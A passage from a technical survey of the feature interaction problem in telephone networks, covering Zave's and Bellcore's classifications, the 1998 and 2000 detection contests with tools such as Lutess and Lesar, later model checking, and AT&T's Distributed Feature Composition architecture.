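*Resource contention* is the simplest cause. Call waiting and three-way calling both use a bridge, a device that connects a line to a second call, and the switch that Au and Atlee describe has one bridge per line. If A is talking to B and accepts a waiting call from C, the bridge is in use and A cannot start a three-way call.

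In *personalized instantiation*, customers set up their own copies of a feature with their own data. If A forwards to B and B forwards to A, each setting is reasonable by itself, but any call to either of them loops. Zave describes a mobility service that takes over Alice's office number and forwards each call to the location listed in her personal data. Whenever that location is her office, the service sends the call to the office number, which sends it back to the service.

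Bob's three-way calling shows what can go wrong with *distributed support*. He can add Carol to a call with Alice if he dials Alice by hand, but not if he clicks on her number in a web-based address book, even though he is using the same telephone. The feature isn't supported for calls placed through the address book.

The interaction between two callbacks involves *timing* and *non-atomic operations*, which have several steps between which other events can occur. In the benchmark's version, A has automatic callback and B has automatic recall, which calls the last person who rang. A calls B, finds the line busy and activates callback. When B hangs up, callback starts to set up the call, and at the same moment B activates recall. Each feature finds the other person's line busy. Both users may then try again, with the same result.

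In that version people have to keep choosing to retry, but Zave gives another that continues automatically once it has started. A feature called "Call ASAP" checks that both telephones are idle, calls its subscriber, and then calls the other party. If any step fails, it waits a short time and starts again. In the example, Alice and Bob are working on something urgent, and both activate the feature while Alice is on another call.

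1. Alice hangs up, and both copies of the feature find both telephones idle.
2. Alice's copy calls Alice, and Bob's copy calls Bob.
3. Alice's copy tries to call Bob, whose line is now busy. Bob's copy tries to call Alice, whose line is also busy.
4. Both copies give up, wait for about the same time, and return to step 1.

The two copies can block each other indefinitely, even though both telephones are idle between attempts. If the network could reserve both lines in one indivisible step, one copy's call would go through. A random waiting time would probably also resolve the conflict, but a designer who tests only one copy of the feature has no reason to add it.

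### Other ways of sorting

Zave's own list has eight common causes, and several don't appear among the Bellcore headings:

- One feature is an exception to a more general one.
- The people on a call have conflicting goals.
- Several features offer treatments for the same condition.
- One feature fills a role that another feature refers to.
- A protocol for two parties has to serve more.
- Features rely on assumptions about technology, which changes.
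- Features compete for a shared resource.
- One signal has several meanings.

Zave expects internet technology to relieve only the last of these. The Bellcore headings describe only things that go wrong, but some of Zave's causes also produce interactions that designers want. For instance, several treatments for the same condition can be useful when they have priorities, as the busy treatments do.

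Au and Atlee classify interactions by how they appear in a model of the system. One feature may interfere with another's steps or its data, take a resource it needs, make one of its states unreachable, or violate a condition it relies on. Six of the 15 benchmark interactions they classify are of the first type. The scheme suits people who build detection tools, but it groups interactions that have little else in common. For example, the pizza case, caused by a limit on database queries, and the forwarding loop, caused by two customers' settings, both make states unreachable.

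Two later schemes move away from telephones. In 2004, Reiff-Marganiec and Turner published a taxonomy of conflicts between policies, which are the rules people set for how a system should treat them. According to Shehata and colleagues, the taxonomy has five main categories, 19 subcategories and ten examples, and concentrates on the social side of the conflicts.

Shehata and colleagues wanted a taxonomy for any kind of software. They divide a system's requirements into properties that must always hold, behaviours that a trigger sets off, and resources. Any two of these can interact, which gives six main categories. The main text divides these categories into 29 types of interaction, each with a rule for detecting it, although the paper's comparison table gives the number of types as 37.

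The generality is sometimes useful. One type is "infinite looping", where two behaviours trigger each other. Their example is a house where one rule heats the rooms to 22 degrees whenever the temperature falls to 20, and another opens the windows at 22 and closes them at 20. The forwarding loop has the same structure. An engineer who knew only the telephone case, filed under "personalized instantiation", might not think to look for a loop in a heating system.

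### Where the schemes disagree

In the earlier example, a caller blocks delivery of their number to someone whose telephone displays numbers. By the Bellcore causes, this is a violated assumption about data, which suggests making the display feature cope better with missing data. On Zave's list it looks more like a conflict of goals, and Bredereke describes it that way too. The caller wants to stay unidentified and the person called wants to know who is calling, so better engineering cannot satisfy both, and somebody has to decide whose wish prevails. The second diagnosis seems more useful here because the number is missing on purpose.

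The sources also disagree about why the "#" key causes interactions. Stepien and Logrippo (1995), in *Feature Interaction Detection using Backward Reasoning with LOTOS*, treat it as an ambiguous signal, which fits the Bellcore heading of limited signalling. In the 2002 article, Bredereke instead blames each designer's assumption that their feature had the keypad to itself. Adding keys should solve the problem if a shortage of keys causes it, but designers who make this assumption could still choose the same key on a much larger keypad, so Bredereke wants one group to be responsible for the whole user interface.

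The taxonomy of Shehata and colleagues gives a third answer, which depends on how the requirements are written. Two behaviours are "non-deterministic" if they have the same trigger and starting state but lead to different states. Pressing "#" triggers both features, but the card's requirement would probably start from "a card call is in progress" and voice mail's from "the mailbox has answered", so a literal comparison of starting states would find no match. The engineer has to notice that a traveller who reaches the mailbox by card is in both states at once. Even then, the interaction counts as an "override" instead if the card feature has priority, and the feature descriptions may not mention priorities.

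Bredereke also objects to the name "feature interaction problem", arguing that it covers separate problems from different domains, and prefers the plural "problems". The 2002 article deals with only one of them, the structure of requirements documents, and uses screening and forwarding to show why it needs its own remedy. A teenager can get round screening by forwarding the family telephone to a barred number and then calling home. Applying forwarding before screening stops this, but if a user who has barred long-distance calls forwards the telephone to a friend in the next town, screening then blocks every incoming call. Both orders fail because forwarding changes what "the person called" means, while screening still uses the old meaning. Bredereke would define the new meaning once and make every feature use it.

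That remedy would not help with a shortage of bridges or two callbacks that start at the same moment. The objection is therefore a persuasive warning against looking for a single cure, and Cameron and colleagues had already conceded much of it when they sorted their examples by cause. It is a less persuasive reason to abandon the common name, because all these cases can meet the same formal definition and so can share a test even if they need different repairs.

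### What a catalogue can establish

One worked example is enough to show that a cause exists or to refute a claim that some design prevents every interaction. Bredereke reports that Kolberg and Magill used the benchmark this way in 1998 to examine Tina, an entirely new architecture for telephone networks. Forwarding loops, mutual callbacks and the conflict over the caller's number were all still possible in Tina.

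The benchmark can't show how common these interactions are, because the people who compiled it were looking for interactions and included nothing else. Eight of its 22 examples involve several users and several components, but that proportion reflects what they found instructive and may have no relation to what customers experience.

Griffeth came closer to measuring frequency by starting from features instead of failures. Eight common features make 28 pairs, and the specifications contained 37 interactions across 20 of those pairs. This suggests that interactions between popular telephone features were normal. But the eight features were not a random sample, and engineers may have already resolved some of the interactions in the specifications. The count also doesn't measure how often a customer would run into one.

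A complete catalogue is even harder to make. The first standard Intelligent Network set had 38 features, which form 703 pairs, and a pair can interact in more than one way. Those pairs don't include cases such as the forwarding loop, where a feature interacts with another copy of itself. Calder and colleagues judge that neither manual inspection nor simple testing can keep up with the number of possible scenarios.

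A taxonomy can look complete because people test it on the examples they already have. Shehata and colleagues report that theirs covers 18 of the benchmark's 22 examples. They attribute the other four to implementation, which their taxonomy deliberately excludes. They add that most critical interactions appear in the requirements anyway. That may well be true, but 22 hand-picked examples cannot establish it. Bredereke would reject the exclusion on the grounds that a complete set of requirements would contain every interaction, at least implicitly.

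## Contests between detection tools

A catalogue of known interactions is a weak test of a detection method because its developers can read the answers first. In 1998 the organisers of a workshop on feature interactions set a harder test. They gave competing teams the same descriptions of telephone features, asked each team to find the interactions with an automated tool, and compared the results with their own list.

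### The 1998 contest

Six teams entered the contest described in *Feature interaction detection contest of the Fifth International Workshop on Feature Interactions* (Griffeth, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2000). The organisers published ten features on 15 February 1998 and wanted results by 15 July. On that day they released two more features, and the teams had until 1 August to find how these interacted with each other and with the original ten. The short second round presumably favoured tools that could handle a new feature quickly, as a telephone company would need. According to *A feature interaction benchmark for the first feature interaction detection contest* (2000), the teams worked from requirements, not finished software, and looked only for interactions between pairs of features.

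Each feature came with a description in English and a formal specification called a Chisel diagram. This is a flow chart with events in its boxes, and each path through it is one possible history of a single call. Du Bousquet, whose team entered the contest, reproduces the diagram for the plain telephone service, which goes roughly like this:

1. A lifts the handset and hears a dial tone.
2. A dials B.
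3. If B is busy, A hears the busy tone and hangs up.
4. If B is idle, B's telephone rings. Either B answers and the billing record begins, or A gives up.

Each feature's diagram changes part of this one. In the diagram for number display, the box in which B's telephone starts to ring also puts A's number on B's display, and the rest of the call is unchanged. Each diagram covers only one call, so each team had to work out what happens when several calls overlap.

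To judge the entries, the contest committee listed the interactions it believed existed between the features and counted those as valid.

### Properties, behaviour, or both

Calder and colleagues sort the formal detection methods of the period by what the engineer has to write down.

Some methods use only properties, so the engineer doesn't have to describe step by step how the switch handles a call. For the screening and forwarding case, the engineer writes "no call from A reaches C" and "every call to B while B is busy goes on to C", adds some facts about the network, and uses a theorem prover or similar tool to check whether all the statements can be true together. They can't if A may call B while B is busy.

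Other methods use only behaviour. The engineer describes each feature as a machine that moves between states, combines the machines, and searches for general signs of trouble, such as a deadlock, an endless loop, a state that nothing can reach, or two different responses to the same event. This search could find the two "Call ASAP" features that keep blocking each other, even if nobody had thought to forbid it. But it might well miss the screening case, because if the screening feature checks only the number A dials, the combined machine connects A to C without any deadlock or loop.

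The remaining methods use both and check the combined behaviour against every feature's stated property, as in the formal definition. They can find the screening violation if somebody has written the screening property.

*Detection of feature Interactions in Intelligent Networks by Verification* (Bredereke, 1996) divides methods more simply into those that check two descriptions against each other and those that need only one. Calder and colleagues keep the behaviour-only methods separate because these offer many ways to define an interaction. They tentatively suggest that these methods may be better suited to finding interactions that nobody predicted. All the methods depend on how detailed the description is. A vague description may not settle what a feature leaves unchanged, while one with too many implementation choices may cause the tool to report clashes between those choices that have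 nothing to do with the features.

### The published entries

Researchr's contents list for the *Computer Networks* special issue on the contest includes four of the six entries. Du Bousquet's team wrote its models in Lustre, a programming language for control systems, and tested them with its own tool, Lutess.

A team from the University of Ottawa used LOTOS, a language that describes a system as processes that take part in shared events. In the thesis *Feature Interaction Detection in a Telephony Network Integrated with Switch-based Features*, team member Fu (2000) counts it as an interaction when one feature prevents another from doing its job. The group later added a step that takes less work before the LOTOS tests. Gorse, Logrippo and Sincennes (2005) describe a version of it in *Formal detection of feature interactions with logic programming and LOTOS*. The engineer first lists each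 feature's preconditions, triggers, results and constraints. A logic program then looks for contradictions among them, and the pairs it flags go on to testing. Many other researchers also chose to filter pairs first. Calder and colleagues take this as a sign that these researchers expected automatic tools to guide manual analysis, not replace it.

Robert Hall's entry used the foreground and background models described earlier. For example, a model of call forwarding has to include some ordinary call handling, such as an idle telephone ringing when somebody dials it, because the model could not run without it. Suppose another feature makes three telephones ring instead of one. A tool that gives every line of both models equal weight will report a contradiction about which telephones ring. If the engineer marks the ordinary ringing as background in the forwarding model, the tool can determine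 that forwarding never required only one telephone to ring. Calder and colleagues put Hall's method in both the behaviour-only group and the mixed group. It looks for inconsistent state changes and inconsistent visible actions. Hall built a special checker for it, while most other researchers in the mixed group used standard tools.

*A Hybrid Model for Specifying Features and Detecting Interactions* (Siddiqi and Atlee, 2000) splits a call into an originating half for the caller and a terminating half for the person called. Each half is a stack of features that includes the basic call model. The layers exchange ordinary call messages, as well as requests, notifications and commands about state changes. The design grew out of *Towards Automated Detection of Feature Interactions* (Braithwaite and Atlee, 1994), which specified features in tables and detected four classes of interaction. Au and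 Atlee had already tested that earlier approach on the Bellcore benchmark by searching the states that a combined model could reach.

### How the winning entry worked

Lutess won the contest's "Best Tool Award". Du Bousquet's team translated each Chisel diagram into small machines, one for each role in the call. Call forwarding, for instance, needed machines for the caller, the person called, and the person who receives the forwarded call. The team then combined the machines into a simulated network of four users, each with up to two features.

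Lustre programs run in ticks of a common clock. At each tick the program reads all its inputs and produces all its outputs, in theory instantly. Because the parts of the model react together, a tool does not have to consider every order in which they might run, which greatly reduces the number of cases. A model of this kind also leaves out delays between parts of the network, so it probably can't show some of the timing problems in the Bellcore catalogue.

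Lutess connects the model to two other programs. One generates the users' actions at random, within limits the tester sets. For example, a user can't hang up twice without lifting the handset in between. The other is an *oracle*, which monitors the inputs and outputs and signals when a property fails.

Purely random users are not very realistic. In a network of four, for example, they dial their own number a quarter of the time. The tester can give some actions higher probabilities, supply typical sequences of actions, or steer the generator toward inputs that might violate a property. The team used 32 to 45 constraints for each set of users and up to 20 of these guides. Building a generator took 6 to 2,000 seconds of computer time, and the more realistic ones took longer. Running 1,000 steps took two minutes.

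The team had 78 configurations to test. Twelve had a single feature, which might still interact with another user's copy of the same feature, and 66 had two different features. The team checked 5 to 10 properties in each configuration, using 10 to 20 sequences of 1,000 to 10,000 steps. Du Bousquet puts the total at around a million test cases for each configuration. Twenty sequences of 10,000 steps come to only 200,000, so the million may count each property check at each step as a separate test case.

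The composition operator that merged the two features' outputs revealed more interactions than the one that gave one feature priority. For instance, when number display was combined with call forwarding, merging revealed that the caller's number appears on the telephone that never rings. Giving forwarding priority hides this interaction. Under either operator, the person who receives the forwarded call doesn't see the caller's number, despite paying for number display. A company that planned to give forwarding priority anyway might reasonably prefer the priority operator's shorter list of interactions.

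Some interactions appear only when particular people subscribe to the features. Lutess needs a fixed list of subscribers for each test, so the team chose several lists by hand for each pair of features to reduce the chance of missing an interaction.

### What Lutess found and missed

Using Lutess, the team found 83 interactions. Du Bousquet reports that three quarters of them were valid and 14 were not, and that the team missed 19 interactions on the committee's list.

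These figures don't quite match. Three quarters of 83 is about 62, which would leave 21 invalid interactions, but if only 14 were invalid, 69 were valid. Perhaps "three quarters" was a rough figure, or referred to the share of the committee's list that the team found. The discrepancy hardly affects that share. With the 19 misses added, the list had about 81 or 88 interactions, and Lutess found 77 or 78 percent of them.

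The team's invalid results came mainly from reading too much into the English descriptions. Teen Line restricts outgoing calls during homework hours unless the caller enters an identity code. The team inferred that the subscriber should not pay for any call during those hours without the code. If the subscriber also has call forwarding, a call that arrives during those hours is forwarded at the subscriber's expense, which violates the inferred property. The committee did not accept this as an interaction.

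It probably made the better guess about what parents want, since a forwarded call doesn't distract a teenager from homework. But a parent who bought Teen Line to control the telephone bill might agree with du Bousquet's team. Zave had the same difficulty with screening, and the Chisel diagrams don't resolve it because they describe what a feature does but not why anyone wants it.

The team also missed interactions because its properties were incomplete. For most features, a call ends when the user hangs up, but with call waiting, the call can continue. Two features interact if one treats hanging up as the end of the call and the other does not. The descriptions didn't define the end of a call, and the team wrote no property about it, so no test case had a check that could have revealed the problem.

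Lutess also helped find ordinary mistakes. Before looking for interactions, the team ran each feature alone and found missing transitions in one diagram and an expected message that the system never sent. The team could also check its properties by replacing the telephone model with the oracle and watching how the oracle responded.

### Testing against exhaustive search

A test that finds no interaction may have been too short. Du Bousquet's team measured how often each feature became active to check that the tests had reached the interesting situations. The team also applied a model checker, Lesar, to the same Lustre models, because an exhaustive search can settle whether a property holds if it finishes.

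The obstacle is *state explosion*. If each of four telephones can be in ten states, the four together can be in as many as 10,000, even without features or billing. The number display diagram has only two states, but two copies of the feature in the four-user network produced more than 2,000 states.

The team tried Lesar on 12 pairs, including some in which a feature was paired with itself:

| | Lutess | Lesar |
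|---|---|---|
| Method | Random tests with guidance | Search of every reachable state |
| Pairs for which the tool could build and run its model | 12 | 8 |
| Interactions found | 12 | 6 |
| Result when it finds no violation | No proof | A proof, if the search finishes |
| List of subscribers | Fixed for each test | Could stay open in some cases |

The six interactions Lesar missed were all in the four pairs it could not analyze. Reducing the network to three users did not help. The size of the features' diagrams poorly predicted which pairs Lesar would fail on. It handled all three pairs that included a cellular feature with 21 states, but not the pair of terminating call screening (3 states) and forwarding on busy (14 states).

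Even when Lesar could build a model, it did not always finish checking it. For two copies of forwarding on busy, it found an interaction after exploring fewer than 100 states but ran out of memory before checking the remaining properties. Du Bousquet reports the same for number display with call forwarding, although that pair is also on the list of four failures. A model checker can therefore find faults in a system too large for it to prove correct.

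Whenever Lesar produced a scenario that violated a property, Lutess had already found the same interaction. Du Bousquet concludes that testing suits the problem better than model checking. That seems fair for the computers of 1998 (the workstation used had 128 megabytes of memory). The agreement is reassuring about the random tests, but both tools used the same properties, so even a complete search by Lesar would not have found the call waiting interactions that the team missed.

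A proof can also mislead if the user model rules out things that real users can do. The team once used Lesar to prove a false property for this reason. Du Bousquet recommends simulating the user model before trusting a proof that depends on it.

### The second contest

The Second Feature Interaction Contest had the same structure. Teams had from 23 August 1999 to 28 January 2000 to work on ten features, and then two weeks for two more. The judges would consider how many of the features a tool's language could describe and how many valid interactions the tool found. The criteria did not include false alarms, so a team had little reason to leave out a doubtful interaction. The committee barred tools that its own members had developed.

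The phase-two page of the Second Feature Interaction Contest describes the two late features, call transfer and group ringing. With call transfer, a subscriber puts the other person on hold, calls a third person and hangs up, which connects the other two. With group ringing, an incoming call rings three telephones, and whoever answers first gets the call.

These features could interfere with each other. Suppose C refuses calls from A. A calls B, who has call transfer. B calls C, which C's screening allows, and then hangs up, leaving C talking to A. Or suppose one of the three telephones in a group has voice mail. After a few rings, the voice mail may take the call while somebody is walking to one of the other two.

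The organisers also encouraged teams to look for interactions among three features. This adds much more work, since twelve features make 66 pairs but 220 groups of three. A three-way interaction may not show up in any pair. For example, if a switch allows two database queries per call and three features each need one, the problem appears only when all three are active.

*Results of the Second Feature Interaction Contest (Analysis)* (Kolberg, Magill and colleagues, 2000) reports that the contest attracted several submissions. Calder and colleagues add that tools in both contests found unexpected interactions. This is better evidence for the tools than a high score would be, since a tool that only reproduces the committee's list gives an engineer no new information.

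Preparing the features was difficult, and the organisers of the Second Feature Interaction Contest had to publish "bug-fixes and clarifications" to their specifications. Reiff-Marganiec, a committee member, later used an example developed for the contest, with features such as split billing and reverse charging, in a doctoral thesis.

### Model checking after the contests

Later researchers found ways to reduce the state explosion. Calder and Miller (2006), in *Feature interaction detection by pairwise analysis of LTL properties*, modelled a basic telephone service and several features in Promela, the input language of the model checker SPIN. They wrote the properties in linear temporal logic (LTL), which can express statements such as "whenever B is busy, the call eventually reaches C".

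When Calder and Miller checked features in pairs, they quickly had too many states and too many versions of each property, because a property has to hold whoever the users are. They made the models smaller, ran the checks with scripts, and used symmetry to apply one result to many cases. For example, if two of four users each forward their calls to another user, there are 54 settings. If the users are otherwise alike, these reduce to four patterns: the two forward to each other, one forwards to the other, who forwards to a third person, both forward to the same third person, or each forwards to a different one. Only one setting of each pattern needs checking. Calder and Miller also used bisimulation to show that two models can match each other step by step, so that a result about one carries over to the other. They describe their analysis as more extensive than others in the field.

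Pairs are only a small part of the possible combinations. Twelve optional features allow 4,096 different systems. In 2011 Apel, Speidel and colleagues explored how to check a whole family of software products without building and checking each one. Their technique, variability encoding, puts all the features into a single program with a switch for each feature, and the checker explores the possible settings together. Much of the work is saved because many products share behaviour. Developers write each feature's properties alongside the feature, so they can still omit a property.

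### The 2003 assessment

Calder and colleagues reviewed a decade of research and found that most case studies, both of formal methods and of systems that act during a live call, included few experiments. The one exception they named was Holzmann and Smith's use of SPIN to verify parts of Lucent's commercial PathStar access server. Researchers generally tested their methods on interactions they already knew about, although the ultimate goal was to find new ones. On this pessimistic reading, "we have failed thus far" and the problem was unsolved.

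The contests only partly address this criticism. The entrants did not have the committee's list when they started, so the 1998 results are stronger evidence than a demonstration on the Bellcore benchmark. But anyone who used the same features afterwards had an advantage. dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists a 2000 workshop paper by Khoumsi and Bevelo called "A Detection Method Developed after a Thorough Study of the Contest Held in 1998". A good result for such a method on the 1998 features would be weaker evidence of how well it would work on new ones.

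The answer key also limits what the scores can establish, because it contained the interactions that a committee believed in. The Teen Line case suggests that another committee might have drawn up a somewhat different list. Researchers still disagree about what counts as a feature interaction. In the talk *WIFI*, Böhm, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) start from a textbook definition that requires behaviour nobody could "easily" deduce from the separate features, but what is easy to deduce varies from person to person.

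Calder and colleagues thought the pessimistic reading was incomplete. In their view, formal methods had greatly improved people's understanding of the problem without solving it, above all by showing that something true of a system can become false when a feature is added. Many researchers also reported that writing a formal description forces engineers to state assumptions they would otherwise leave vague. The Lutess results give some support to this defence, because trying to explain the tool's 19 misses exposed an unstated assumption about when a call ends. But that happened only after the committee had supplied its list, which a company developing a new feature would not have.

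The effect on real telephone networks is harder to judge because companies were reluctant to discuss their methods. Calder and colleagues could only assume that industry had taken up some of the research.

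## Architectures that prevent interactions by construction

The contest tools searched for interactions among features that were already designed. A company can also restrict in advance how features may affect each other, so that some interactions cannot arise and the rest follow a predictable pattern. One architecture that does this is Distributed Feature Composition (DFC), which AT&T has used in public service. Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave had the idea in December 1996, according to the project history *Distributed Feature Composition*. They published it in 1998.

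In *From Architecture to Requirements*, Zave put the productivity of one group developing software for a large telephone switch at one line of code per meeting.

### Boxes, internal calls and the router

In DFC each feature is a *box*, a small program that runs at the same time as the others. An *internal call* links one box to the next and resembles a telephone call on a network without features. One box places the call, another receives it, and it carries signals in both directions along with any sound or video. A customer's call is a chain of boxes with an interface box for a telephone at each end. Software engineers call this arrangement *pipes and filters*, because each filter processes what arrives through one pipe and sends the result down the next.

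Four rules keep the boxes separate. Boxes share no state, so they affect each other only through signals on internal calls, and each feature usually has its own stored data. A box is *transparent* when it has nothing to do, which means it passes every signal along and its presence can't be observed. When it does have something to do, it is *autonomous* and needs no help from other boxes. Finally, a box is *context-independent*, so it has no information about what is at the other end of its internal calls, and its programmer must not rely on any. Bond, Cheung and colleagues, in *Experience with Component-Based Development of a Telecommunication Service*, add that every box is optional, so an engineer can remove one without changing its neighbours.

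The *router* chooses the next box in the chain using the setup signal that begins each internal call, the customers' subscriptions and a fixed order of features called the *precedence*. The setup signal contains the source address, the target address and a record of the route so far. In the 1998 design, the route had three zones, for the features of the source, the dialed number and the target. Zave's later, simplified version has only a source region and a target region.

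Suppose Alice subscribes to outgoing call screening and has put Carol on her list. Bob subscribes to voice mail and to forwarding on busy, set to Carol's number. Nobody has a feature in the dialed zone. Alice calls Bob while he is on the phone.

1. The box for Alice's telephone sends the router a setup signal with Alice as the source and Bob as the target.
2. The router finds Alice's screening feature and adds a screening box. Bob is not on the list, so this box continues the call with the same two addresses.
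3. Alice has no other source features, so the router looks up Bob's target features. Voice mail comes first in the precedence. The voice mail box has nothing to do yet and continues the call.
4. The router adds the forwarding box, which also continues the call.
5. Bob has no more features, and the router connects the chain to the box for his telephone.

From left to right, the chain now runs: Alice's telephone, screening, voice mail, forwarding, Bob's telephone.

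### Who gets the busy signal

Bob's telephone answers the setup signal with a busy signal, which travels back along the chain. Voice mail and forwarding can both handle a busy line, but the forwarding box is nearer the telephone and receives the signal first. It absorbs the signal and places a new internal call with Carol as the target. Voice mail never receives a busy signal, so it stays transparent.

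If Carol's line is busy too, a second busy signal comes back to the forwarding box. A box that tries only one number passes this signal on, and voice mail then takes a message. Most customers would probably be happy with that.

With the opposite precedence, voice mail is nearer the telephone. It absorbs the first busy signal and answers the call, so forwarding on busy never does anything, although Bob is paying for it and both boxes work as their programmers intended. The two features interact by the formal definition in either order. The rule of composition decides which one acts, as it did with the priorities that Zave gave to busy treatments, but here the priority comes from a box's position in the chain.

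When the forwarding box changes the target to Carol, the router looks up Carol's features and adds them too. People want this interaction. In one of Zave's examples from other systems, Carol has turned on do-not-disturb, but her telephone still rings because the feature does not apply to forwarded calls. Under DFC, do-not-disturb applies to forwarded calls automatically.

Alice's screening fares worse, because she ends up connected to Carol, the one person she barred. Her screening box checked Bob's number in step 2, but the setup signal with Carol's number starts further down the chain and never passes through that box. Rearranging Bob's features cannot help, since Alice's box comes before all of them. A designer would have to add a signal that carries Carol's number back to the screening box before anyone starts talking.

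### What the architecture excludes

Zave writes that the architecture eliminates interactions in which one feature overwrites another's variable. Two boxes also cannot act on the same busy signal at once, because the signal reaches them one after the other. The company can start selling voice mail without editing the forwarding box.

Many other interactions remain possible, and whether they occur depends on the order of the boxes. Zave considers a subscriber with five features: voice mail, call blocking, selective forwarding, Parallel Ringing (which rings several telephones at once) and Quiet Time (which asks callers whether their call is urgent). Several things could go wrong:

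- Call blocking plays a ringing sound to an unwelcome caller without ringing any telephone. Voice mail treats this as an unanswered call and offers to take a message.
- Quiet Time turns away a caller whose calls the subscriber wanted forwarded.
- The subscriber's own telephone is busy, so voice mail answers while Parallel Ringing is still ringing the others.
- Nobody answers a forwarded call, but forwarding has disabled voice mail.

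In a chain, one order seems to avoid all four. Blocking goes nearest the network, followed by voice mail, selective forwarding, Quiet Time and, nearest the telephone, Parallel Ringing. But five features have 120 possible orders, and DFC will assemble any of them, including those that produce a wrong system even though every box follows the rules.

Sometimes more than one order is defensible, and somebody has to decide which behavior the customer should get. For example, Mid-Call Move transfers a conversation to another telephone. If the subscriber has a second caller on hold through call waiting, one order moves both callers. The other can move only one, so it either forbids the move or drops the caller on hold.

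### Sounds in the voice channel

In DFC, a busy signal is a message between boxes. Touch tones, recorded prompts and spoken commands instead travel in the voice channel. Engineers call this *in-band* or *audio* signalling. Zave explains in *Audio Feature Interactions in Voice-over-IP* that internet telephone services still needed audio signalling because the older telephone network offered no other interface that designers could extend, and most internet services reached each other through that network.

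Precedence works for a busy signal because any feature that handles busy lines can sensibly respond to it. But a touch tone is usually meant for one particular feature, and the tone doesn't identify which. In the calling card case, the card feature absorbed a "#" that the traveller had meant for voice mail. N-way calling also absorbs touch tones, because people in a conference use them for commands such as muting themselves. If a family on a conference call adds their travel company's automated line, they can't use its menu.

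Opening a voice channel can also give another feature a false signal. Suppose Alice has a personal number with a Find Me feature, which tries several telephones until it reaches her. She asks a conference service to call that number at 2 p.m.

1. The conference server calls, and Find Me starts to search.
2. Find Me opens a voice channel to play "please wait while I locate Alice for you".
3. The server takes the open channel to mean that a person has answered, and it asks for a PIN.
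4. Nobody enters one, so the server hangs up before Alice can reach a telephone.

Every box here obeyed the four rules, so Zave adds three conventions that all features must follow. The first is that the signal that opens a voice channel must be distinct from the signal that reports success.

Second, a feature may use the voice channel only while it holds a request or outcome signal, which acts as a token. This keeps prompts from overlapping in, for example, a collect call to a company switchboard. The collect feature receives the request first and asks the caller's name. It passes the request to a routing feature, which asks where to direct the call, and then do-not-disturb asks whether the call is urgent. When somebody answers, the success signal travels back to the collect feature, which asks whether that person will pay.

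Third, if a feature adds another call after the first has succeeded, it must provide the dial tone, ringing or busy sound itself. The telephone may not do so, because it is already in the connected state.

The Session Initiation Protocol (SIP), the main standard for setting up internet calls, did not distinguish an open channel from a successful call when several features were involved, so AT&T's engineers added a "preliminary" tag to their messages. Zave reports that the techniques worked in a public service but that the boxes were "really difficult" to program. *About Feature Interaction* acknowledges that the techniques also leave some audio interactions unsolved. The token rule does not seem to settle the calling card case, for instance, because the traveller presses "#" after the call has succeeded.

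### Features that change addresses

Features often replace one number with another while a call is being set up. Zave points out that this affects whom people believe they are talking to, whom they reach if they call back, and which features the router includes. Her remedy is to rank addresses by how abstract they are. A group is more abstract than a person who represents it, and a person is more abstract than the telephone where that person happens to be. Features then have to obey these constraints:

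- A feature on the called side never changes the source address.
- A feature on the caller's side may replace the source address only with a more abstract one.
- A feature on the called side may replace the target address only with a more concrete one.

The physician's two features fit these constraints. One makes the source address more abstract by showing patients the professional number, and the other makes the target address more concrete by finding the physician's telephone when a patient calls back.

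The first constraint rules out the forwarding feature that replaced Alice's number with Bob's and so defeated Carol's call blocking. The other two prevent endless loops, because every change of target must move down a finite ranking. They also guarantee privacy, since boxes on the caller's side of a change of target cannot observe the new target. Zave emphasises in *Ideal Address Translation* that none of this requires features to cooperate explicitly, and that new features can be added without changing the old ones.

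The constraints can also forbid legitimate behavior. Bob's personal number and Carol's are equally concrete, so the third constraint appears to forbid Bob from forwarding to Carol. It prevents the loop in which two people forward to each other by forbidding either one to forward to the other. Zave concedes that one constraint is deliberately too strong for one legitimate use. Existing features may break the constraints, and so may networks that the company does not control. Engineers can then enforce the constraints in part of the network, or work out which guarantees still hold. Zave made most of the progress on this problem after giving up on accommodating every existing system.

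The privacy guarantee also makes Alice's screening problem harder. If Bob's features replace his number with another, boxes on Alice's side cannot observe the new number. That is desirable if Bob wants to keep his private number secret, but the screening box needs the new number.

Ranking the addresses doesn't always put the right feature in charge. Alice calls a sales group, whose feature selects Bob, but Bob's mobile telephone is off. His personal voice mail is nearer the telephone than the group's feature, so it gets the failure signal first and offers to take a message. It would be better for the group's feature to find another salesperson. Because the ranking fixes where the more abstract features are, a designer can add an extra token to coordinate the two without tailoring either feature to the other, but somebody has to notice the problem first.

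### Choosing the order

The address rules do not order the features that belong to a single number. Some switches have hundreds of features, and n features have n! possible orders. Zimmer and Atlee (2005), in *Categorizing and Prioritizing Telephony Features*, tried to make choosing an order manageable by sorting 35 features into categories by purpose and ordering those categories.

In *Ordering Features by Category* (2012), Zimmer and Atlee applied the idea to 352 features from manufacturers' manuals, the Bellcore benchmark and the second detection contest. They set aside 84 that work in the telephone itself, handle administration or deal with emergencies, and sorted the other 268 into 14 categories, such as blocking, billing and delegating. They split call forwarding between two categories, depending on whether it follows the subscriber or passes the call to somebody else. Zave drew much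 the same distinction in 1995.

They then wrote down principles for a good system. "Hard" principles, such as abandoning calls to or from a blocked number, must always hold. "Soft" principles, such as logging unsuccessful calls, should hold where possible. Under the logging principle, Return Call, which records the caller's number, comes before a do-not-disturb version of voice mail, which takes a message, for the same reason that call logging had to come before do-not-disturb.

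A program searches for orders of the categories that satisfy every hard principle and violate as few soft ones as possible. Fourteen categories can be ordered in about 87 billion ways, so the program starts by checking the 182 ordered pairs. If putting billing before blocking violated a hard principle, the program could discard half of the full orders without simulating them.

Zimmer and Atlee also sketch a proof that any sequence of features that follows the best category order is best by the same principles. The proof assumes that each feature behaves like a typical member of its category. It does not establish whether the principles are the right ones, and Zimmer and Atlee describe the choice of categories as subjective. They think only a human expert can order the features within a category, because their goals are too similar for a program to choose between them. Emergency features need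 manual treatment because of national and local regulations.

They exclude interactions between a caller's features and those of the person called, because there is no accepted view of how most of these should turn out. The interaction between Alice's screening and Bob's forwarding is one example.

### DFC in service

AT&T CallVantage, a consumer service, was the company's first public service for calls over broadband. Its advanced features ran on DFC. According to Bond and colleagues, the team delivered 11 complex features within two months of starting the project, a speed they believed to be unprecedented. The features included Mid-Call Move, voice mail and a conference feature for ten people. Later releases brought the number of named features to 15. A typical call between two subscribers had about 20 feature boxes. *Distributed Feature Composition* reports that the service had 100,000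 customers.

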